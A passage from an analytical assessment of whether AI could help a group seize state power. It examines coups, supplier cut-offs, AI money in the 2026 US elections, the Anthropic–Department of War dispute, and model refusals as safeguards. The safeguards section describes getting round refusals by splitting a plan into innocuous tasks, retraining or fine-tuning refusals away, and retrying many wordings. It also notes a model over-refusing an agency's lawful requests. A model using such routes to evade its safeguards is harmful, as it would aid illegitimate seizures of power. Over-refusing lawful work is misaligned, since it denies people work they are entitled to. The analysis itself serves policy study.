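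Intruders are also safest when nobody knows who they are, but a group that wants to rule has to identify itself, because officials cannot obey an anonymous person for long. If the group said it was behind the disruption and demanded obedience, the police would know whom to arrest. It might still extort concessions by threatening further attacks, but each attack gives technicians a chance to find out how the group got in, and the government can restore its systems from backups.

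Disruption could matter more during a coup, when a few hours may decide the outcome. In July 2016 Turkish plotters occupied the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private television channel by video call and urged people to resist. A group able to cut such calls might have kept him off the air. Loyal commanders unable to reach one another might also have reacted more slowly.

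But plotters need communications too. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, the plotters have to persuade them quickly that the coup is succeeding. An officer whose phone and television have stopped working knows that something is wrong but not who is winning, and he may well stay in barracks or wait for orders from his usual superiors. A blackout is most useful to plotters who already have troops in the right places and only need to delay a response.

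Forethought describes a more direct use of hacking, in which a group disables or takes over an army's autonomous weapons. If those weapons did most of the fighting, the group could gain military force without soldiers' consent. The strict claim excludes that possibility. Hacking today's army might ground its aircraft or jam its radios, but thousands of soldiers would still have rifles.

### Where the route depends on soldiers

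The strongest case for the military route involves a president who already has a small loyal force. Suppose a targeting cell of 20 people and a few drone crews will follow his orders, while the rest of the army is undecided. The loyal force could watch the roads into the capital and threaten to bomb any unit that set out to stop him. The threat could persuade the other soldiers to stand aside, though it would not make them obey him, so software might reduce the number of troops he needs.

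The threat works only if almost nobody defies it, because an attack could fail or backfire. The crews would have to be willing to kill fellow soldiers, and the mechanics would have to keep the drones flying. The undecided units might have air defences, or comrades at the same base who could arrest the crews. Singh found that officers want to avoid a civil war, and an attack on one unit could turn others against the president.

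An outside force that kills or captures a leader does not gain control of the state either. CSIS mentions reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. Soldiers carried out the raid, and Maduro's vice-president then took over the government.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much labour remains after an army has destroyed its targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* puts the US force at about 230,000 at the outset and 340,000 after three weeks. Of the initial force, 125,000 were in Iraq, or roughly one soldier for every 200 Iraqis. The invaders had the targeting cell that Probasco uses as the standard of efficiency, and their aircraft sometimes hit a new target within five minutes of its detection. They overthrew the government in three weeks. According to the Modern War Institute, a research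 centre at the US military academy, nobody in the Bush administration expected the armed resistance that followed. The United States then had to keep large numbers of troops in the country for years.

A ruler in his own country may need fewer troops than a foreign invader, because many people will accept his authority and the existing police know the streets. But he still has to trust the people closest to him. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in 1984, and a targeting system would not have removed her need for guards.

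An outside group with today's software could therefore cause disruption, and the owner of a vital network could obstruct a military operation, but neither could hold a city. A president with loyal troops could direct them with fewer analysts and planners, but in the invented country he would still need 300 soldiers to act and 11,200 to stand aside. The assessor should reduce those numbers only if machines can do a soldier's work without a crew, or if there is evidence that a credible threat would keep the other units in their barracks.

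## Testing the economic route: cut-offs, revenue and political influence

A group without its own troops might still put pressure on a government. It could withdraw a service the government cannot do without, pay to get friendly politicians elected, or become the state's main source of income. An assessor has to find out whether any of these would let the group decide who may produce, trade and receive payment, or would only give it influence.

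### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the first kind of pressure in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As Akimitsu summarises the argument, a large state steers trade towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so a break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

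Hirschman stressed that leverage also depends on how long and painful it would be for the weaker side to adjust. A simple inequality expresses this for a computing service. Let *L* be what the customer loses each day without the service, *T* the number of days it needs to get a substitute working, and *C* the cost of doing what the supplier demands. Giving in is cheaper for the customer if

*C* < *L* × *T*.

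Suppose a benefits ministry would lose $3 million a day without its cloud provider and would need 60 days to move elsewhere. If the provider threatened to cut it off, the ministry would save money by accepting any demand that cost less than $180 million. With a tested backup that it could start in two days, that limit would fall to $6 million. The ministry may still refuse a demand below the limit, because a provider that succeeds once can make another. The provider also risks losing its other customers, who will wonder whether they are next.

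The price of a service is a poor guide to how much the customer depends on it. Akimitsu finds that a higher price for one input barely changes the cost of the finished product if that input is a small part of the total, so the greater threat is losing the input altogether. An office may pay only a few dollars a month for each employee's email account but be unable to work without email.

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended Hirschman's idea to networks. They argued that a state with legal authority over the central points of an economic network can deny its adversaries access and gather information from what passes through. On this account, the leverage belongs to the state that can give the supplier orders, and those orders may go against what the supplier wants.

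### When Microsoft withdrew its services

Three disputes from 2025 allow a test, all of them involving Microsoft.

In February of that year President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies that serve a sanctioned person risk heavy penalties. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account, and that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton and lost access to his bank accounts in Britain. Microsoft disputes part of this, saying it never suspended its services to the court as a whole and was in contact with the court throughout the process that ended in Khan's disconnection. Its statement leaves unclear who made the final decision.

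One person can open a new email account in minutes, but the court needed much longer to replace Microsoft. Its plan to move to openDesk, a German office suite, became public in October, eight months after the sanctions. During those months, the judges refused to withdraw the warrants.

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off its email and other services a few days later. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without warning on its own interpretation of European law, and that this law did not bind an Indian company. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and switched to the Indian email provider Rediff. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month. It gave little public explanation, beyond saying it was discussing continuity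 of service with the EU. The refinery kept running throughout, but at a reduced rate because many shipowners would not carry its products.

The pressure over Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, came from journalists, employees and some investors. The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported on 6 August that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft commissioned an outside review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had not known what the unit was storing, and that the review had relied on Microsoft's business records, not the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings before Microsoft acted, and its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon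 instead. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

In each case the supplier, or whoever was pressuring it, could only block service. The court did not drop its warrants, Nayara did not cut its ties with Rosneft, and Unit 8200 took its recordings elsewhere. In the Khan and Nayara cases, the decisive pressure came from governments, as Farrell and Newman's account would predict. A group that commanded the American government could use Microsoft against others in the same way, but Microsoft's executives could not have used the sanctions for their own purposes.

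The customers recovered quickly in part because they mostly lost email and storage, which many companies sell. A tax office that has built its programs around one provider's database might need a year or more to move, so it should not be given the same low *T* as Nayara.

These cases probably also understate how powerful cut-offs are. If a supplier privately threatens to withdraw and the customer gives in, no service stops and journalists have nothing to report. The public cases are therefore mostly ones in which the supplier made no threat or the threat failed. But each public case encourages other customers to prepare a substitute, so a supplier that uses its leverage openly will probably have less afterwards.

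### Buying political power

A supplier may prefer to influence who makes the laws rather than openly confront the government. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales described how this could become self-reinforcing. A company with market power can afford to buy political influence and has a strong motive to do so, because a change in the law could take its profits away. If it succeeds, its influence protects its market power, and the profits pay for more influence. A bakery with forty competitors lacks the spare profits and has less to protect. Akimitsu discusses this alongside a 2008 model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which an elite that loses a formal advantage, such as control of appointments, can spend more on informal power to make up for it.

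The US elections of November 2026 show how much influence heavy spending of AI money could buy. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives figures for the two main networks.

| Network | Position on AI | Main backers | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
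|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | Anthropic, its chief executive and other safety advocates | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's record looks better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a committee supports 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help and ten with a 50 per cent chance. It should expect to win 43 of the 50 races, or 86 per cent, even if its money has no effect. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern in the record of the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC, which claimed a 92 per cent success rate. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites,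 but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

White's earlier count, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combines the cryptocurrency and AI industries. By the morning after the election, they had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the count is weaker evidence about AI companies than the total suggests.

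Individuals spent more than the AI networks did. Elon Musk gave over $445 million. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, $205 million of it went on a failed attempt to win a Senate seat in Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million.

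These losses do not prove that money has little effect. Most of the largest donors had backed the president's party, which usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In the competitive Senate races, the Democratic candidates' own campaigns had also raised and spent more than their opponents' campaigns. The donors' spending might have had much more effect in a closer year.

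#### The New York primary

The most expensive contest between the AI networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted despite spending less. But the winner had co-sponsored the same law, as Gautam Mukunda pointed out in a Bloomberg column.

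Mukunda thinks the spending may have worked in another way, because every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying members of Congress would be much more afraid of voters. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Legislators' votes on AI over the next two years will be better evidence of whether the spending influenced them than the election results.

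Leading the Future also lost some support because of the primary. Brockman had already given it $25 million, but he withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

#### Influence over the winners

A donor cannot make a successful candidate keep a promise. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida. He then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates the group helped most, called for federal guardrails.

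Money is probably more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators can block AI regulation. If existing law already suits the company, Zingales's cycle requires little more than blocking new laws. But Leading the Future's backers wanted Congress to pass a national law that would override state laws. Blocking federal action would have left laws like New York's in place.

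The two networks also wanted opposite things from Congress, so adding their spending together to measure the AI industry's political power would combine the resources of opponents. Even the combined total of about $117 million is small compared with their backers' wealth, so a lack of money is unlikely to limit them. A group planning to seize power would face a harder problem, because a legislator who will oppose a safety bill in return for campaign support may refuse to help suspend an election.

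### A worked example: AI revenue as a share of world output

Some people take the growth of AI companies' revenue as a sign that they will soon control the economy. An assessor can check how large that revenue is by dividing it by world output, then counting how many times it would have to double to reach 1 per cent:

doublings = log₂(1% of world output / annual revenue).

Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish them before selling shares to the public, while OpenAI does not publish accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's third-quarter figure to an unnamed person and notes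 that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026.

| Revenue | Annual amount | Share of world output | Doublings to reach 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.004% | 8.0 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $67.8 billion | 0.054% | 4.2 |
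| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $40.0 billion | 0.032% | 5.0 |
| Both, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $107.8 billion | 0.085% | 3.5 |

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four assumes that revenue stays at that level for a year. It was rising, so other methods give higher figures. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* mentions two figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September, $50 billion and $70 billion. Even using the larger figure only reduces the combined number of doublings to 3.2.

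How soon the two companies' combined revenue would reach 1 per cent of 2026 output depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters. At 47 per cent a quarter, it would double about every five and a half months and reach that level in about 19 months. At 10 per cent a quarter, it would take about six and a half years. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already fallen from over 140 per cent to 47 per cent, so the faster projection is not a reliable forecast.

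### Why revenue share is a poor measure of control

Dividing the companies' revenue by world output overstates their share of the economy, because world output counts only the value each business adds, while revenue also includes what the business paid its suppliers. If Anthropic charges a customer $100 and pays a cloud company $70 of it for computing, the two companies record $170 in revenue between them, but the world has not produced $170 worth of services.

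Much of the money is also promised to other people. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It has to pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The company still has plenty of cash, with holdings of $131 billion according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), but its managers cannot freely spend its revenue on gaining political control.

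Hirschman's reasoning also applies to Anthropic's customers. Five of them provided roughly $8 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. If they can switch to another model more easily than Anthropic can replace them, they have leverage over the company.

Income also does not show who gives the orders. An investor could be entitled to a large part of Anthropic's future profits and have almost no say in what its computers do. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic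 for as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

Comparisons with other industries suggest that revenue is a poor guide to leverage. The American retailer Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year, more than half of 1 per cent of world output and over six times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined on the figures above. It has considerable influence over its suppliers and local politics but doesn't govern anyone. Starlink earned far less than Walmart in 2022, yet Musk's decision about its coverage could stop a naval attack. To measure leverage, the assessor should list the essential services that depend on a company and estimate *L* and *T* for each, whatever the company earns from them.

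### A state that no longer needs its people's work

Revenue may matter more if it goes to the government. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the *resource curse*, the tendency of some states with large oil or mineral incomes to neglect their citizens. A government funded by income tax needs people healthy and educated enough to earn money, and it has to worry about strikes, while one funded by oil needs only the oil field and a few people to run it. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would have the same effect in every industry. Companies and states would earn their income from machines and have less reason to invest in people or listen to them.

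*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and the state each help to keep the others responsive to people, so a loss of human influence over one spreads to the others, which makes the problem harder to escape. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to push for laws that make it easier to replace more workers.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that oil-rich governments tend to become more authoritarian under revolutionary pressure, which supports part of the argument. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and its government has remained accountable to its voters. The source of a state's income seems to matter less where people can already remove their rulers.

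A rough calculation shows how far the United States is from living on AI revenue. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, and over four-fifths of that came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. Suppose it taxed the whole of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at the 21 per cent corporate rate, although the tax really applies to profits and both companies had operating losses in the third quarter. It would raise

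0.21 × $107.8 billion = $22.6 billion,

or about 0.4 per cent of its income. Chip-makers and investors also pay tax on what they earn from AI, so the full contribution is larger. Still, the government would lose most of its income if Americans stopped working, and it would lose very little if these two companies closed.

A small country could become dependent much sooner. Ireland gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, and ten companies, most of them foreign, pay over half of that. It still holds competitive elections, but when the European Commission ordered it in 2016 to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government spent eight years contesting the order in court. That is strong evidence of influence, and an assessor could look for similar behaviour in countries that come to rely on data centres for income.

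### The East India Company comparison

At least one company has combined commercial income with the powers of a state. Mukunda compares AI companies with the British East India Company, which merchants founded in 1600. It minted coins, ran courts, and eventually had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's own. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it raised them during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned shares in the company or received payments from it.

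The comparison shows that a company can govern, and that its political connections can protect it while it does great harm. The members of parliament on the Company's payroll are a better example of Zingales's cycle than anything in the 2026 elections. Britain took control of the Company's territory and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857, but by then the Company had ruled much of India for about a century.

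The Company, however, gained power through war as well as economic dependence. Its troops won the battles of Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, and the defeated Mughal emperor then granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers, who can leave, rather than taxpayers. They also operate under governments that could arrest their executives, whereas the Company ruled people who lived thousands of miles from London and had no vote there.

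Mukunda suggests, based on the war in Ukraine, that an AI company may not need a quarter of a million soldiers because drones could do their work. That answer doesn't support the strict claim, which excludes autonomous weapons. The East India Company's army was mostly Indian soldiers under British officers, and the rebellion that ended the Company's rule began when some of those soldiers refused to use the cartridges it had issued.

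## Checking the safeguards: law, contracts, staff and model refusals

The East India Company's soldiers became an unplanned check on its power. A government that runs on computers may face other checks. Lawmakers can forbid a use of AI, a supplier can exclude it by contract, an engineer can refuse to set it up, and a developer can train a model to refuse the order. For each safeguard, the assessor asks how it would stop a controlling group, who could remove it, and what happened when someone relied on it.

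### Law and policy

The most plausible version of the strict claim is a self-coup, which is illegal almost everywhere. But the law stops the president only if judges rule against him in time and officials obey the rulings. The lawsuits over DOGE show how slowly courts can rule when the government holds the evidence.

Existing laws may also not cover what AI makes possible. An American agency that needs a warrant to get someone's location from a phone company may be able to buy similar data on millions of people from a broker. This gap in the law mattered less when no agency had enough analysts to read all the data.

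Some limits that sound like law are only policy. For example, the US requirement for human judgement over the use of autonomous weapons comes from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier can use a contract to forbid things that the law allows. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in its work for the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

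American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that surveillance law was not written with AI's abilities in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without a person deciding. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

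#### The department's case

The department argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the government, but argues that commanders can't be sure they can rely on a product if its supplier keeps control over its lawful uses.

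That worry is reasonable if a commander has to settle the meaning of a contract during an attack. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, denied under oath that the company had ever wanted to approve operations. According to her declaration, which appears in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

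On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that excludes a company from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

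Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the department six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, but the next day Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

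#### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin blocked the measures in March with an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

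The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge under the other law and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. He also concluded that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's opinions, whereas Lin had found the opposite. Judge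 Karen Henderson dissented, saying that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct, as the words around it do.

The National Law Review points out that the majority's reading might apply well beyond AI, to any software company that can cut off a customer who does not pay. Suppliers now have a stronger reason to avoid restrictions that a future government might dislike.

#### What rival suppliers agreed to

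OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Trump acted against Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. CDO Magazine (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract, and that OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety systems.

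It is disputed whether these limits are as strict as Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) complains that OpenAI has offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the surveillance claim misleading at best. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said law and department policy already reflected the company's principles. If the contract forbids only what law and policy forbid, the department can loosen some of the limits by changing its own policy.

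OpenAI may have more practical control, however, because it serves its models from the cloud. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered. If the department had used Claude on a classified network to search Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told it.

Other companies were willing to compete for the work. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that Hegseth told Anthropic many suppliers had never raised such concerns. It also reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

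#### The position in December 2026

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, while Lin has set aside the other one. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

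The government has cut only some of its ties with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Michael said on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". But on 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to approved security teams across the US public sector.

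#### How much the contract protected

The contract was better at alerting the public to possible misuse than at preventing it. The department had to ask for the change, Anthropic refused, and the public learned which uses were in dispute. That does not mean the department planned either use. A president preparing a self-coup might break the contract without asking, and the supplier might never know.

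A refusal also protects little if other suppliers can do the same work. Suppose a president needs only one of four suppliers, and each has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is

0.7⁴ = 0.24,

or 24 per cent. Their decisions are unlikely to be independent. The other three may become more willing after watching the government punish the first, or less willing if the first wins in court. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to resist. It told Lin that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, yet it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in within the three days.

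### Models trained to refuse

Anthropic has also tried to put a safeguard into the model. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and conduct it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic observes that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed help from many others, such as soldiers, officials and employees. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic. These refusals are meant to restore the check that Forethought fears AI will remove.

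The constitution gives Claude three questions for judging legitimacy: whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. Most requests would be far less obvious, so Claude would have to use its judgement.

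OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on who may give the model instructions. OpenAI's rules take priority over those of a business building a product, and the business's take priority over the user's. The spec prohibits using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. It also instructs the model not to enforce law or morality, for example by reporting a user on its own initiative. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to decline openly and avoid sabotage, and for now asks it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing.

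A refusal by either company's model therefore need not alert anyone outside the conversation. If a model refuses to help stop a judge's pension, the official who asked can close the window and try another model, whereas a clerk who refused the same order could tell a colleague or a journalist.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed *law-following AI*, AI agents designed to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users but indifferent to the law. They think the requirement matters most for agents doing government work. Under the proposal, a legislature would write most of the rules, so a company would not have to decide what is legitimate.

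#### Retraining

The simplest way to remove a refusal is to retrain the model. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine the company's legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it. Claude needs to allow this because its first training may have gone wrong, but it means the safeguard depends on the people in charge of training. Anthropic also asks Claude to stop helping if someone steals the model or bypasses the company's official processes. This does not protect against a leader who controls those processes, although the leader would still need engineers to do the retraining.

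Users of an open-weight model can often train away its refusals for little money and without the developer's involvement. An assessor also cannot assume that a government's version of a model behaves like the public version, since Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution.

#### Judging legitimacy

Model refusals are most likely to fail when a group can divide its plan into ordinary tasks. Suppose a tax ministry asks a model to look for errors in the tax returns of 500 people. The ministry chose them because they give money to the opposition, but the model receives only their names and figures. The request looks legitimate, so the model does the work.

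Even when a model has all the facts, the law may be unclear. Lin and the appeals court considered the same dispute within a month of each other and disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic. A law-following model would have had to choose between them, or accept the executive's interpretation until a higher court ruled. In a self-coup, the president's lawyers would probably interpret the law in a way that made his orders look lawful.

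#### The maker's veto

A soldier who refuses an illegal order decides for himself, but a company decides in advance what every copy of its model should refuse. This gives the company power to block the government, and Judge Katsas relied on that in upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

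The court had some evidence that refusals could obstruct lawful work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to Lin, Anthropic worked promptly to fix this, and nobody at the agency thought the company had acted maliciously. A company could publish a list of what its model refuses and let independent people test those refusals, so that the government knew what it was buying. The company would still have a veto, but the government could predict when the model would refuse.

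#### Persistence

Copies of one model provide less protection against illegal orders than separate people do. Among 2,000 clerks, some may refuse an illegal order whatever the wording, but if the order goes to 2,000 copies of one model, a wording that gets one copy to comply will probably work on most of the others.

The group can also keep trying. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of attempts to give it a certain order, and an operator privately tries 100 different wordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

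1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63,

or 63 per cent. Monitoring can reduce this if someone outside the group sees the failed attempts. There is no record of a model receiving a real order to help with a coup, so the assessor should treat refusal in that situation as untested. In the Hugging Face incident, refusals by some agents did not stop the others.

### Staff

Employees can refuse to do work they object to, and they can see things that outsiders cannot. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and some resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

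In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In Lin's case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking about catastrophic misuse. But their employers could still sell to the department.

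Staff do not always act as a check on their leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because they would have been hard to replace. A similar threat could stop an executive who gave an illegal order, if the staff knew about the order and agreed it was wrong.

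The employer can weaken this safeguard by dividing the work so that few people understand its purpose, or by dismissing those who object. Secrecy makes both easier. Engineers working on a classified system may face prosecution for describing it to a journalist, so a legal way to report wrongdoing to a court or legislature is especially valuable to them.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

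On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them permanently. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These *embedded evaluators* could notice a model with its safeguards removed, or a large computing job that nobody could explain. METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows how useful such access can be, but OpenAI set some of the terms.

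An evaluator the company can dismiss is in a similar position to its employees. The arrangement would be stronger if a contract guaranteed the evaluator's access and required the evaluator to say publicly when the company withdrew it. Evaluators at an AI developer would also see little of what a government does with the developer's models on the government's own classified computers.

Later that month, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

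A company that signs the accord may create binding duties when it carries it out. For instance, an auditor it contracts with can sue for breach, though the company can usually end the contract. Unlike the accord, New York's AI safety law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is legally binding. Neither the law nor the accord protects much against a self-coup. The accord restrains companies and leaves oversight to someone the president chooses, and the New York law regulates developers, not what the president does with their products.

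### The coup report's proposals

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends several safeguards, some of which could work with existing systems.

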